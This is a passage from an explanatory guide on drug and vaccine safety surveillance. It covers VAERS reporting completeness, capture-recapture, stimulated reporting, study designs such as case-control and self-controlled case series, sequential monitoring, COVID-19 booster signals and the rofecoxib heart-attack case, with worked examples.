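### Completeness for US vaccines

Reporting of serious events after vaccination in the US appears to be more complete. In *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, Miller and colleagues (2020) estimated how complete it was for anaphylaxis and Guillain-Barré syndrome. Anaphylaxis is a severe allergic reaction that usually starts within minutes or hours. In Guillain-Barré syndrome, the immune system attacks the nerves and causes weakness or paralysis.

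They divided the reporting rate from published reviews of VAERS data by the incidence researchers had found in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, the network of health records described earlier. They did not match individual patients. With invented numbers, if VAERS receives 2 reports of a condition per million doses and the Datalink shows 8 cases per million doses, completeness is 2/8, or 25%.

| Vaccine | Anaphylaxis | Guillain-Barré syndrome |
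|---|---|---|
| Seasonal influenza | 13% | 12% (2012–13 vaccine) |
| Pneumococcal polysaccharide | 13–27% | |
| Varicella (chickenpox) | 21% | |
| Live zoster (shingles) | 24% | |
| Human papillomavirus, four-strain | 24% | 64% |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | 25% | |
| 2009 H1N1 pandemic influenza, inactivated | 76% | 15–55% |

Miller and colleagues also cite earlier estimates that VAERS received reports of 47% of the cases of intussusception (a bowel obstruction in infants) that followed rotavirus vaccination, and 68% of the cases of paralytic polio caused by the oral polio vaccine.

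Dividing one rate by the other works only if both describe the same thing. If VAERS reviewers accept a looser diagnosis than the Datalink researchers, or count cases over a longer period after the dose, the ratio will be too high. The people enrolled in the Datalink may also differ from other people who received the vaccine. Both conditions are so rare that a few more or fewer cases in the Datalink would change the result considerably. The table gives ranges because Miller and colleagues had more than one study to work with. For Guillain-Barré syndrome after the 2009 pandemic vaccine, the highest estimate was almost four times the lowest.

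The share of cases that VAERS captures varies too much to be treated as fixed. For the same HPV vaccine, it captured 24% of anaphylaxis cases and 64% of Guillain-Barré cases. It captured 13% of anaphylaxis cases after the seasonal flu vaccine and 76% after the pandemic flu vaccine. Doctors were probably more alert to health problems after the pandemic vaccine because it was new and given in a mass campaign.

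*Anaphylactic Reactions to COVID-19 Vaccines* used passive reports and found rates of anaphylaxis that agreed well with those from population studies. The National Academies' workshop summary *Vaccine Safety Forum* (1997) describes an FDA study in which VAERS reporting rates varied substantially between states. It also describes CDC research showing that people report severe events more completely than mild ones.

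### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

Researchers often have no complete list of cases to compare with the reports. Capture-recapture lets them estimate the total from two incomplete lists. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. They catch, mark and release some fish, then later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator has reports of 47 cases of a disorder. A hospital study has found 50 cases in the same area and period, and 30 patients appear on both lists. The regulator therefore has 30 of the hospital's 50 cases, or 60%. If the hospital's cases are typical, the regulator has 60% of all cases, so its 47 reports imply a total of

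47 ÷ 0.60 = (47 × 50)/30 ≈ 78

The two lists together contain 67 different patients (47 + 50 − 30), so about 11 cases are on neither. Allowing for chance alone, an overlap of 30 out of 50 is compatible with completeness anywhere from about 46% to 72%.

The calculation assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other case to be on the other list. That is often untrue, because a severe case is more likely to reach both. Suppose there are really 100 cases, 50 severe and 50 mild. Each source independently finds 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones:

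| | Actual cases | On list A | On list B | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 40 × 40/32 = 50 |
| Mild | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 × 10/2 = 50 |
| All together | 100 | 50 | 50 | 34 | 50 × 50/34 ≈ 74 |

When the analyst combines all the cases, the estimated total is about a quarter too low, and estimated completeness is 68% instead of the true 50%. Analyzing severe and mild cases separately fixes the problem here, but only because the invented records include severity and no other difference between patients matters. No calculation can recover a type of case that neither source could have found, such as an illness that no doctor diagnosed.

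The estimated total can also be too high. If doctors who report a case to the hospital researchers feel they have done their duty and don't inform the regulator, the overlap will be too small. Clerical mistakes have the same effect. If mistyped birth dates hide 5 of the 30 matches in the first example, the estimated total rises from 78 to 94, and completeness appears to be 50%.

The 47% figure for intussusception came from an analysis of this type. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (Verstraeten et al., 2001) linked VAERS reports about the first rotavirus vaccine, which its maker had withdrawn, to cases from two studies of intussusception. The analysis used only the 19 states and seven months that all three sources covered. Matching infants by birth date, sex, state, and dates of vaccination and diagnosis produced 35 matches among 84 cases. If the sickest infants were more likely to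 appear in both VAERS and the studies, the true share of cases reported to VAERS was below 47%.

In the linked data, intussusception was 22.7 times as likely as normal between 3 and 7 days after vaccination and 4.4 times as likely between 8 and 14 days. These estimates are plausible because they are similar to what the two studies had found separately.

### Unreported, undiagnosed and symptomless cases

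A case can be missing from the reports because a doctor diagnosed it but didn't report it, because no doctor diagnosed it, or because the patient never felt ill. Smallpox vaccination in the US military shows how much an estimate of unreported harm depends on which of these cases researchers include. The vaccine can cause inflammation of the heart muscle (myocarditis) and of the heart's outer lining (pericarditis).

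Engler, Montgomery and colleagues (2023), in *Myocarditis and pericarditis recovery following smallpox vaccine 2002–2016*, reviewed VAERS reports about service members, 2.5 million of whom had received the vaccine. They confirmed 352 cases of myocarditis or pericarditis (13.8 per 100,000 people vaccinated) that met the official case definitions, including four deaths. They contrast this rate with the 78.3 to 345.6 per 100,000 found in prospective studies, in which researchers follow people from the day of vaccination and check their hearts. Taken at face value, these rates imply that the VAERS review counted between 4% and 18% of the true number of cases.

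One of the prospective studies shows how active checks found the extra cases. In *A Prospective Study of the Incidence of Myocarditis/Pericarditis*, Engler, Nelson and colleagues (2015) followed 1,081 people who received the smallpox vaccine. They asked about chest pain, breathlessness and palpitations, recorded the heart's electrical activity, and measured troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, before and after vaccination. Five people had symptoms and met a case definition, a rate of 463 per 100,000. This rate is above the range in the 2023 paper, even though that paper cites the study. With only five cases, the 95% interval is wide, from 150 to 1,079 per 100,000.

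Only two of the five had sought medical care on their own. The other three came to light because the researchers asked about symptoms and tested their blood. Another 31 people had a rise in troponin without any heart symptoms, which the researchers called "possible subclinical myocarditis". Depending on which of these people count as cases, the VAERS rate of 13.8 looks more or less complete:

| Who counts as a case | Cases among 1,081 people | Rate per 100,000 | 13.8 as a share of that rate |
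|---|---|---|---|
| Those who sought care on their own | 2 | 185 | 7% |
| Everyone with symptoms who met a case definition | 5 | 463 | 3% |
| Also those with only a rise in troponin | 36 | 3,330 | 0.4% |

The first row is very uncertain because it rests on only two cases in 1,081. That count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 22 to 668 per 100,000, so VAERS may have captured as little as 2% or as much as 62% of the cases in which people sought care.

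A larger comparison suggests that most of the missing cases were never diagnosed. The 2015 paper cites an earlier search of military medical records for 347,516 people who first received the vaccine in 2002 and 2003. The search used diagnosis codes and found 56 cases, or 16.1 per 100,000. This is close to the 13.8 from VAERS, though the two groups differ somewhat. If doctors had diagnosed many more cases without reporting them, the records should have shown a much higher rate than VAERS. Doctors may well have mistaken chest pain in a fit 23-year-old for a sore muscle, and some patients said emergency departments had considered them too young for heart trouble.

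The same limitation applies to the VAERS percentages for other vaccines, because the Datalink only contains illnesses that a doctor saw and recorded. That includes nearly every case of paralysis but a smaller share of mild chest pain, so a high completeness figure based on medical records can still leave out many cases.

The missing cases may not be serious harms. All the cases in the prospective study resolved with conservative treatment, and people who never saw a doctor did not meet the hospitalization criterion often used to define "serious". The symptomless troponin rises are even harder to classify. None occurred in a comparison group of 189 people who received flu vaccine, whereas about five would be expected at the smallpox group's rate. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the smallpox vaccine probably did affect the heart. Troponin returned to normal in every case with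 a later sample, but the long-term significance of the rises is unknown. Counting them as myocarditis cases would put a laboratory finding in the same category as an illness that sometimes kills.

The number of such findings also depends heavily on the test. Two prospective studies found rates of 316 and 2,867 per 100,000. Engler and colleagues (2023) attribute the difference to how sensitive the tests were and to only one study comparing each person's blood before and after vaccination.

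### When publicity or a request increases reporting

Ordinary passive surveillance would probably have produced fewer than 13.8 reports per 100,000. The military ran a 24-hour call centre and a network of vaccine specialists who helped doctors submit reports. About 75% of the 352 cases reached these staff directly, through doctors, patients, the call centre or other agencies. Staff found the other 89, or 3.5 per 100,000, by going through reports already in VAERS. Some of the cases that reached staff directly would no doubt have entered VAERS without the programme, so the rate without it would have been between 3.5 and 13.8 per 100,000.

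This is stimulated reporting, a rise in reports that follows publicity or a request, without a rise in harm. The extra reports are often genuine cases that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, so they can improve an estimate of the total. But they make it difficult to compare one period with another. Suppose a vaccine always causes 10 cases of some illness per million doses, and that people normally report 20% of them. After a television documentary, they report 60%:

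| | Actual cases per million doses | Completeness | Reports per million doses | Reports × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the documentary | 10 | 20% | 2 | 10 |
| After the documentary | 10 | 60% | 6 | 30 |

In this invented example, reports of harm from a vaccine tripled after a documentary, although the vaccine is no more dangerous than before. An analyst who still multiplies reports by 5, the correction factor worked out before the documentary, will overestimate the harm threefold.

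Several checks can help separate stimulated reporting from a real increase. If many new reports describe illnesses that began months before the publicity, people are reporting old cases. Sorting reports by date of illness instead of date of arrival removes part of the artificial jump. Health records are a better check, because publicity doesn't change the number of past hospital admissions for a diagnosis, though it may lead more patients to seek tests afterward.

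Encouraging people to report harms can also reveal a harm sooner. Engler and colleagues (2023) say that the military programme was the first to verify the signal for myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, in young and mostly white men. They say this was because its staff had learned from the smallpox campaign to look for new heart symptoms. Several of them worked in that programme, so they are not neutral judges of its success. They also point out that V-safe, the CDC's smartphone survey for newly vaccinated people, did not include chest pain among the symptoms users could select.

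### Multiplying reports by a fixed number

People who know that reports are incomplete often multiply them by one factor to get a "true" total. The factor is 1 divided by completeness, so the estimates above imply very different ones:

| Event | Completeness | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis after 2009 pandemic flu vaccine | 76% | 1.3 |
| Paralytic polio after oral polio vaccine | 68% | 1.5 |
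| Intussusception after rotavirus vaccine | 47% | 2.1 |
| Specific serious drug reactions, median of 19 studies | 15% | 6.7 |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2012–13 flu vaccine | 12% | 8.3 |
| All adverse drug reactions, median of 37 studies | 6% | 17 |

The most popular factor, 100, is much larger than any of these. Critics of vaccines often claim that fewer than 1% of vaccine adverse events are reported, and multiply VAERS counts accordingly. The claim usually goes back to a 2010 report by Lazarus and colleagues at Harvard Pilgrim Health Care, a US health insurer. They used software to search patients' electronic records for possible reactions after vaccination, and it flagged one for 2.6% of about 1.4 million doses. A flag meant only that something in the record, such as a new diagnosis or an abnormal laboratory result, might be a reaction. They gave the "fewer than 1%" figure as a general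 remark about all vaccine adverse events, and did not get it by checking how many of the flagged cases had reached VAERS.

The remark is quite plausible if it covers every sore arm and mild fever. The smallpox figures show that a percentage below 1 can easily arise when the count includes people who never felt ill. But the factor is far too high for serious events. Applied to reports of intussusception after the first rotavirus vaccine, it would give 47 times the number of cases that Verstraeten and colleagues' estimate implies. Even for Guillain-Barré syndrome after the 2012–13 flu vaccine, where VAERS had the lowest completeness that Miller and colleagues found, the result would be 12 times too high.

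Multiplying the reports by a correct factor still only estimates how many people had the event after using the product, whatever the cause. If doctors had reported 38 of the 380 coincidental deaths in the earlier example, multiplying by 10 would correctly give 380 deaths, none of them caused by the vaccine. So the analyst has to subtract the background cases after multiplying, and any error in the factor carries over into the difference.

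When nobody has measured completeness for the product and event in question, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single factor. The regulator in the first hypothetical vaccine example had 15 reports and expected 20 background cases. If completeness could be between 12% and 76%, as it was for the vaccines that Miller and colleagues examined, the 15 reports represent between 20 and 125 cases. The vaccine could then have caused between zero and about 105 cases among a million people.

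## How do retrospective studies estimate the rate of a harm?

Hospitals and insurers record illnesses for treatment and billing, so researchers can search their records for cases that nobody reported. The records also show who used the product, so researchers can calculate the rate of cases among users. In 2017 the FDA set up a programme to search records this way for vaccines and other biological products, as *A Computable Phenotype Algorithm for Postvaccination Myocarditis/Pericarditis Detection Using Real-World Data* notes. To estimate how many of the cases the product caused, researchers also need a comparison.

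### Comparing users with other people

In a cohort study, researchers follow people who received the product and people who did not, and count the new cases in each group. Suppose 60 of 200,000 users develop an illness within a year, compared with 30 of 200,000 non-users. The incidence is 30 per 100,000 among users and 15 among non-users, so the rate ratio is 2 and the attributable risk is 15 per 100,000 per year. The ratio alone gives little information about how many people the product harms, because a doubling could mean one extra case per million users or one per hundred.

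The calculation assumes that without the product, both groups would have had the same incidence. If the groups differ in age or health, the researchers have to adjust for the difference.

A case-control study starts from the illness. Researchers collect people who have it (cases) and similar people who don't (controls), then check how many in each group had used the product. If 40 of 100 cases and 100 of 400 controls had used it, the odds ratio is

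(40/60) ÷ (100/300) = 2

For a rare illness, the odds ratio is close to the rate ratio. Researchers need detailed histories of only 500 people instead of several hundred thousand. But they chose the number of controls, so these 500 people can't show how common the illness is, and the incidence has to come from another source. A nested case-control study solves this problem by taking its cases and controls from a cohort of known size.

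The controls have to represent the population the cases came from. If researchers studying a painkiller recruited their controls from an arthritis clinic, unusually many of the controls would be taking the painkiller, and it would look safer than it is.

### Comparing people with themselves

A self-controlled case series includes only people who had the event, and compares how often it occurred shortly after exposure with how often it occurred at other times in the same people. A person's sex, genes and long-term illnesses are the same in both periods, so they can't explain a difference. According to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, Farrington introduced the method in 1995, and it became widely known through a study of whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. The method suits vaccines that nearly everyone receives, because the few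 unvaccinated people may have medical reasons for not being vaccinated, as *Adverse events following first and second dose COVID-19 vaccination in England* points out.

In an invented example, 2 million people each receive one dose of a vaccine. During a year of records, 60 of them develop a nerve disorder, 12 in the 14 days after the dose and 48 in the other 351 days.

Rate in the risk window: 12/14 = 0.857 cases per day

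Rate at other times: 48/351 = 0.137 cases per day

Rate ratio: 0.857/0.137 ≈ 6.3

At the ordinary rate, 14 days would have produced 14 × 0.137 ≈ 1.9 cases. The vaccine therefore accounts for about 10 of the 12 cases, which over 2 million doses is an attributable risk of about 5 per million doses. Allowing for chance, the rate ratio could be from about 3.3 to 11.8.

The last step requires the number of doses, which can't be calculated from the records of 60 patients. Its result also depends on how complete the records are. If they miss a fifth of cases at all times of year, the rate ratio is still 6.3, but the true attributable risk is 6.3 per million instead of 5.

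*Risk of herpes zoster after exposure to varicella*, a British study of shingles, lists three assumptions behind the method. One event must not make another more likely, a problem researchers often avoid by counting only the first. The event must not end the observation early, for example by killing the patient. The event also must not change the chance of a later exposure.

The last assumption often fails for vaccines, because people who fall ill postpone their appointments. The weeks before a dose then contain unusually few cases, which lowers the ordinary rate and raises the ratio. Researchers can leave those weeks out of the comparison period. If none of the 48 cases in the example occurred in the 30 days before the dose, leaving out those days shortens the comparison period to 321 days and lowers the ratio from 6.3 to 5.7. A harder problem arises when an illness after the first dose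 stops a patient from having the second. The Italian study *Postmarketing active surveillance of myocarditis and pericarditis following vaccination* used a version of the method designed for this situation.

Anything else that changes the risk of illness during the observation period can also bias the estimate. If most people receive a vaccine in November and the illness peaks in December, the risk window will contain extra cases even if the vaccine has no effect on the illness. Researchers therefore have to adjust for season and, over longer periods, for age. Drugs that people take every day for years are harder to study this way, because there may be few unexposed days for comparison.

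### Testing while the data accumulate

Many people may receive a harmful product during the two years a careful study takes. Analysts can instead test the records every week or month as they come in, but repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If a single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten tests at regular intervals as the data accumulate have about a 19% chance of producing at least one.

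Sequential monitoring uses a stricter threshold to keep the overall chance of a false signal at 5%. The Vaccine Safety Datalink pioneered this approach for vaccines, using the maximized sequential probability ratio test, which *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes. Before monitoring begins, analysts calculate a critical value from the number of planned looks and the amount of data they expect. At each look, they find the level of risk that best fits the data, then divide the likelihood of the data at that level by the likelihood with no increase in risk. They declare a signal as soon as the logarithm of this ratio exceeds the critical value.

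When the expected number of cases is known, the logarithm equals

observed × ln(observed/expected) − (observed − expected)

Suppose analysts have set the critical value at 3.5 and expect 4 cases by the eighth week. If they observe 10, the test statistic is 10 × ln(2.5) − 6 ≈ 3.2, so they keep monitoring. With 11 cases it is 4.1, and they have a signal. In a single test, 10 cases would have been strong evidence, since chance alone would produce at least that many less than 1% of the time, but testing repeatedly requires a stricter threshold.

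*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a test of sequential monitoring methods on old records. The methods detected four of five known drug risks and raised no signal for drugs chosen because they were not expected to cause the adverse events.

The threshold only controls false alarms due to chance. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early test of the Datalink's method on two kinds of whooping cough vaccine. The older kind was known to cause more seizures in children, yet it appeared to cause fewer in the data. The likely explanation was that the health organisations had become better at recording seizures by the time the newer vaccine came in. Data from earlier tests can also change later, although the usual methods assume that they stay fixed. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* tries to solve this problem.

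### What a signal meant for COVID-19 boosters

FDA researchers used insurance records to look for 17 types of adverse event after third doses of the Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines between August 2021 and early 2022. Three commercial databases covered about 6.2 million doses in adults under 65. Medicare, a US public insurance programme, covered another 6.7 million in people aged 65 and over. For each type of event, the researchers divided the incidence in a risk window after the dose by the incidence in an earlier period, usually 2019.

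A result counted as a signal if the whole 95% interval for the rate ratio lay above a value set in advance. In Medicare that value was 1. In the commercial databases it was 1.25, 1.5 or 2.5, depending on the event. Four types of event produced signals in the main analysis:

| Age | Event | Vaccine | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–64 | Anaphylaxis | Pfizer | 4.92 (2.20–10.98) |
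| 18–64 | Anaphylaxis | Moderna | 5.70 (1.69–19.21) |
| 18–45 | Myocarditis or pericarditis | Moderna | 3.38 (1.51–7.58) |
| 65 and over | Bell's palsy | Pfizer | 1.11 (1.03–1.19) |
| 65 and over | Pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) | Pfizer | 1.05 (1.001–1.100) |

Doctors already knew that these vaccines could cause anaphylaxis and myocarditis, so the signals in younger adults are believable. The two Medicare signals, for Bell's palsy and pulmonary embolism, are much weaker. When staff read medical charts for related studies, fewer than 20% of the patients coded as having Bell's palsy really had it. Earlier studies of pulmonary embolism had given contradictory results, including an apparent protective effect of third doses.

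Running more tests also produces more false signals. If the researchers tested all 17 events for both vaccines in Medicare, with a 2.5% chance of a false signal each time, they should expect about one even if the vaccines had no effect on these events. They also did not adjust for patients' health, so a 5% excess of blood clots could arise because COVID-19, which causes clots, was more common than in the comparison period.

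The lack of a signal is also weak evidence of safety in some cases. In the commercial databases, the value for Guillain-Barré syndrome was 2.5, so a vaccine that doubled the risk would almost never have produced a signal. The FDA treats this kind of analysis as a screening test, and its researchers have followed up signals from earlier doses with self-controlled case series in Medicare data.

### Rofecoxib and heart attacks

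Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller used mainly for arthritis. Older painkillers of its type, such as naproxen, can cause ulcers and stomach bleeding. Rofecoxib belonged to a new group, the COX-2 inhibitors, which companies developed to avoid these side effects. The FDA approved it in May 1999. About 5,000 patients had taken it in the trials before approval, and the agency saw no increase in heart attacks or strokes among them.

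The first clear warning about rofecoxib came from VIGOR, a trial Merck ran to show that the drug was easier on the stomach. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either naproxen or a high dose of rofecoxib. Rofecoxib roughly halved serious damage to the gut. But about 0.5% of the patients on rofecoxib (roughly 20 people) had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen (roughly 4).

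The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. To account for a fivefold difference by itself, naproxen would have to prevent 80% of heart attacks. Gurkirpal Singh of Stanford University told a Senate hearing that even aspirin prevents only about 20% to 35% (Senate Finance Committee, *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx*, 2005).

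Meanwhile, Merck's research chief said that worldwide reports from doctors and patients had not turned up anything of concern, according to *Limitations Of FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System Highlighted By Vioxx* (2004), an article in the Pink Sheet, a drug industry publication. Steven Galson of the FDA said it was "almost impossible" to separate heart disease caused by a drug from the millions of cases that occur each year anyway.

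If a drug doubles the risk of a heart attack, it causes half of the heart attacks among its users, but doctors can't tell which half, so they have little reason to report them. In *COX-2 Inhibitors*, an editorial in the New England Journal of Medicine, Drazen (2005) contrasts this with sudden liver failure, which is so rare that reports can reveal an increase. He calls it an "uncomfortable conundrum" that reports are worse at revealing increases in common events, because those increases harm far more people.

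After VIGOR, David Graham, an FDA drug safety scientist, and his colleagues carried out a nested case-control study using health records from Kaiser Permanente, which provides health care to more than 6 million Californians (Graham, Campen and colleagues, 2005, *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death in patients treated*). Their cohort was 1.4 million people who had filled a prescription for rofecoxib or a related painkiller between 1999 and 2001. They identified 8,143 people who had been admitted with a heart attack or had died suddenly of heart disease, and 31,496 controls of the same age and sex from the same region. They then compared which drugs the two groups had a current supply of.

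| Rofecoxib dose | Cases | Controls | Odds ratio compared with celecoxib (95% interval) | Odds ratio compared with past use of any such painkiller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All doses | 68 | 196 | 1.59 (1.10–2.32) | 1.34 (0.98–1.82) |
| Up to 25 mg a day | 58 | 188 | 1.47 (0.99–2.17) | 1.23 (0.89–1.71) |
| Over 25 mg a day | 10 | 8 | 3.58 (1.27–10.11) | 3.00 (1.09–8.31) |

The evidence against the high dose is fairly strong, although it rests on 18 people. The result for the standard dose is less certain, because both confidence intervals include 1. Rofecoxib looks worse next to celecoxib, its main competitor, partly because celecoxib users had slightly fewer heart attacks than past users. One author had been a consultant to Pfizer, which sold celecoxib, and to lawyers suing over rofecoxib. Naproxen users had an odds ratio of 1.14 compared with past users, which is hard to reconcile with Merck's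 theory that naproxen was strongly protective.

Merck withdrew rofecoxib on September 30, 2004, because of results from another randomised trial, APPROVe, in which it tested whether the drug could prevent growths in the colon. This time there was a placebo group. Among 2,586 patients, 45 of those on the standard dose had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 25 on placebo. No company had started a trial designed mainly to measure the heart risk, and Drazen argues that starting one in 1999 could have prevented many heart attacks and perhaps deaths.

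### How many heart attacks did rofecoxib cause?

An FDA memo by Graham estimated, based on 92.8 million prescriptions, that Vioxx might have contributed to 27,785 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths between 1999 and 2003 (PNHP, *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks*, 2004). Two weeks later, Graham called that number extremely conservative and gave a range of 88,000 to 139,000 (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). The published study gives 88,000 to 140,000.

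Nobody counted these cases. Graham and colleagues multiplied the amount of use by a background rate and by the extra risk seen in trials:

extra cases = years of use × background rate × (rate ratio − 1)

Americans filled 106.7 million prescriptions for rofecoxib, 17.6% of them for a high dose. For the background rate, the researchers used 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 people per year, taken from earlier studies of similar patients. They took a rate ratio of 5 for the high dose from VIGOR and 2 for the standard dose from APPROVe. If each prescription lasted 25 days, an assumption that reproduces the published range, the calculation is as follows:

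| | Standard dose | High dose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of use | 6.0 million | 1.3 million | 7.3 million |
| Rate ratio | 2 | 5 | |
| Extra cases at 7.9 per 1,000 a year | 47,600 | 40,600 | 88,200 |
| Extra cases at 12.4 per 1,000 a year | 74,700 | 63,800 | 138,500 |

The range reflects only the uncertainty about the background rate, but the rate ratios are uncertain too. VIGOR had about 20 heart attacks in one group and 4 in the other, which is compatible with a true ratio anywhere from under 2 to over 14. Replacing the trial ratios with the ratios of 1.5 and 3.7 from an early version of the Kaiser results lowers both totals by about 42%.

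The background rate may also be too high. *Tips from Other Journals*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, summarises a pooled analysis of rofecoxib trials in which the typical rate in the control groups was only 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years. With that rate, the same calculation gives about 16,000 extra cases. But trials tend to enrol healthier people than the people who ordinarily take a drug, so 16,000 is probably too low.

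Merck and the FDA rejected the estimates. Merck's chief executive said that nobody could estimate the number of cases from the available data, according to the Pink Sheet's *Merck, FDA Dispute Safety Reviewer’s Estimate Of Vioxx-Related Events*. Sandra Kweder of the FDA told the Senate hearing that "these are not real deaths" but the output of a mathematical model. She also said that equal numbers of patients had died in the two arms of the VIGOR trial.

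Her remark about the model is true, but nobody can identify the individual patients behind any attributable risk, and those patients are still real. The equal deaths in VIGOR are weak evidence because chance could easily hide the few extra deaths we would expect. The rofecoxib group had about 16 extra heart attacks, and if 30% to 44% of them were fatal, the range Graham used in his testimony and the paper, we would expect only five to seven extra deaths.

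The number also depends on what patients would have taken instead. Drazen notes that trials found heart risks with three COX-2 inhibitors, so a patient who switched from rofecoxib to one of the others might not have avoided the risk. An estimate in the tens of thousands is reasonable, but the evidence doesn't support a precise figure.

### Why users differ from non-users

The most common problem in these studies is confounding, which means that something other than the product makes the groups differ in how often they fall ill. Often it is the reason for using the product. Suppose doctors prescribe a harmless painkiller mostly to older patients, because they believe it is gentle on the stomach. Older patients have 20 heart attacks per 1,000 people a year and younger ones have 5:

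| | Older people | Younger people | Heart attacks in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 users | 8,000 | 2,000 | 160 + 10 = 170 |
| 10,000 non-users | 2,000 | 8,000 | 40 + 40 = 80 |

In this invented example, users have more than twice as many heart attacks as non-users, although the drug does nothing. Comparing users with non-users in the same age group removes the difference.

Confounding can also hide a harm. In the Kaiser study, celecoxib users had more signs of heart disease to begin with than rofecoxib users. Rofecoxib's odds ratio compared with celecoxib was 1.32 before adjustment and 1.59 after. But researchers can only adjust for factors they have data on. Kaiser's files had no reliable data on smoking, family history or low-dose aspirin, so the team telephoned a sample of the controls and reached 817 of them. Users of the different drugs gave similar answers, which makes it less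 likely that these factors explain the result.

Confounding may also explain why later reconstructions of the rofecoxib case disagree. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports a ratio of 4.5 for heart attacks in European records as early as the third quarter of 2000. That ratio is well above the doubling that Graham and colleagues took from APPROVe, so part of it may reflect the poorer health of people who needed the drug. Still, a ratio that high would have justified a closer look four years before the withdrawal.

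### Wrong diagnoses and missing exposures

Diagnosis codes in insurance records exist mainly for billing, and their accuracy varies. In studies that Graham and colleagues cite, 92% to 95% of patients with a main hospital code for a heart attack really had one. For Bell's palsy after COVID-19 vaccination, the figure was below 20%.

Wrong diagnoses usually make a product look safer. If only 20% of the coded cases are real, and a vaccine doubles the real ones without affecting the mistakes, the rate ratio in the records will be

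0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

The opposite can happen if doctors examine users more closely and so record more diagnoses in them, right or wrong.

Missing records of exposure have a similar effect. Insurers may not know about a painkiller bought without a prescription, or a dose from a mass vaccination site that never sent a bill, so some users are counted in the comparison group. If a product doubles the risk and 30% of the comparison group actually received it, that group's incidence is 1.3 times the true background rate, and the rate ratio falls from 2 to 2/1.3, or about 1.5. The FDA researchers reduced this problem in the booster study by adding state and local vaccination registers to the commercial insurance data.

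The tablet strength on a prescription can differ from the patient's daily dose. In the Kaiser study, some patients with 25 mg tablets took two a day and others cut 50 mg tablets in half. Reviewers who didn't know which patients had had heart attacks therefore worked out the actual doses from the prescription histories.

### How many cases a study needs

A study can measure everything correctly and still miss a harm because there are too few cases. For two groups of equal size, a useful approximation is

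events needed per group ≈ 2 × 7.84 / (ln rate ratio)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. The factor of 2 accounts for chance variation in the counts of both groups.

For a doubling of risk, ln(2) is 0.693, which squared is 0.48, so each group needs 15.68/0.48, or about 33 events. For a 5% increase, ln(1.05) is 0.0488, so each group needs about 6,600 events. A study therefore needs about 200 times as many events to detect a 5% increase as to detect a doubling.

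The formula assumes that the two groups have about the same number of events, which is only roughly true when the ratio is large. For a doubling of the rate, a fuller calculation gives about 24 events in the comparison group and 49 among users. If the event normally affects 1 person in 10,000, finding 24 cases takes about 245,000 people per group, close to the 250,000 that Morris calculated for a trial. Trials rarely have groups that large. Health records can supply them, but may still contain too few cases of a rare outcome such as suicide.

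The effect of low power is visible in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, which used British records to ask how soon researchers could have detected the problem. Comparing current users with past users, the researchers found these rate ratios for heart attacks and other major cardiovascular events:

| Time since the drug reached the market | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
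|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.51 (0.06–4.33) |
| Year 2 | 1.48 (0.95–2.32) |
| Year 3 | 1.46 (1.18–1.81) |

The estimates for the second and third years are almost the same, but only the third is statistically significant. The second-year result does not rule out an increase, because its interval included more than a doubling.

More data reduces the role of chance but not confounding. A study with 6,600 events per group can detect a 5% increase, but that increase may exist only because users were slightly sicker to begin with. This makes the small rate ratios from Medicare hard to interpret.

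### Checking for confounding with negative controls

Researchers can check for hidden confounding with a negative control, such as an outcome that the product can't plausibly affect. Suppose vaccinated people break their wrists 20% less often than unvaccinated people in the month after vaccination. A vaccine can't protect wrists, so the vaccinated people were probably healthier or more careful to begin with. A rate ratio of 1.0 for a heart condition in the same people could therefore conceal a harm. If their risk without the vaccine would have been 20% lower than that of unvaccinated people, a ratio of 1.0 would mean that the vaccine raised their risk by 25%, since 1/0.8 is 1.25.

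*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* tested national records every month and used colonic diverticulitis, an inflammation of the large bowel, as a negative control. Positive controls, harms the product is already known to cause, instead check whether a study misses real harms. If a study can't find those, its failure to find a new harm is weak evidence that the product doesn't cause it.

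Researchers can also run many negative controls and measure how far their rate ratios fall from 1. Suppose 50 outcomes that a drug can't cause have rate ratios between 0.8 and 1.4, each based on enough cases that chance matters little. A ratio of 1.3 for the outcome of interest could then be due to similar bias, even if its confidence interval is narrow, but a ratio of 4 would be much harder to explain that way. Empirical calibration uses the spread of the controls to widen the confidence interval, and *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* combines this method with sequential monitoring.

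A negative control detects only a bias that affects it in the same way as the outcome under study. Comparing rates of broken wrists may show that one group is frailer, but it is a poor check on whether that group contains more smokers, because smoking affects the risk of a heart attack far more than the risk of a broken wrist.

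## Why do estimates change after rollout?

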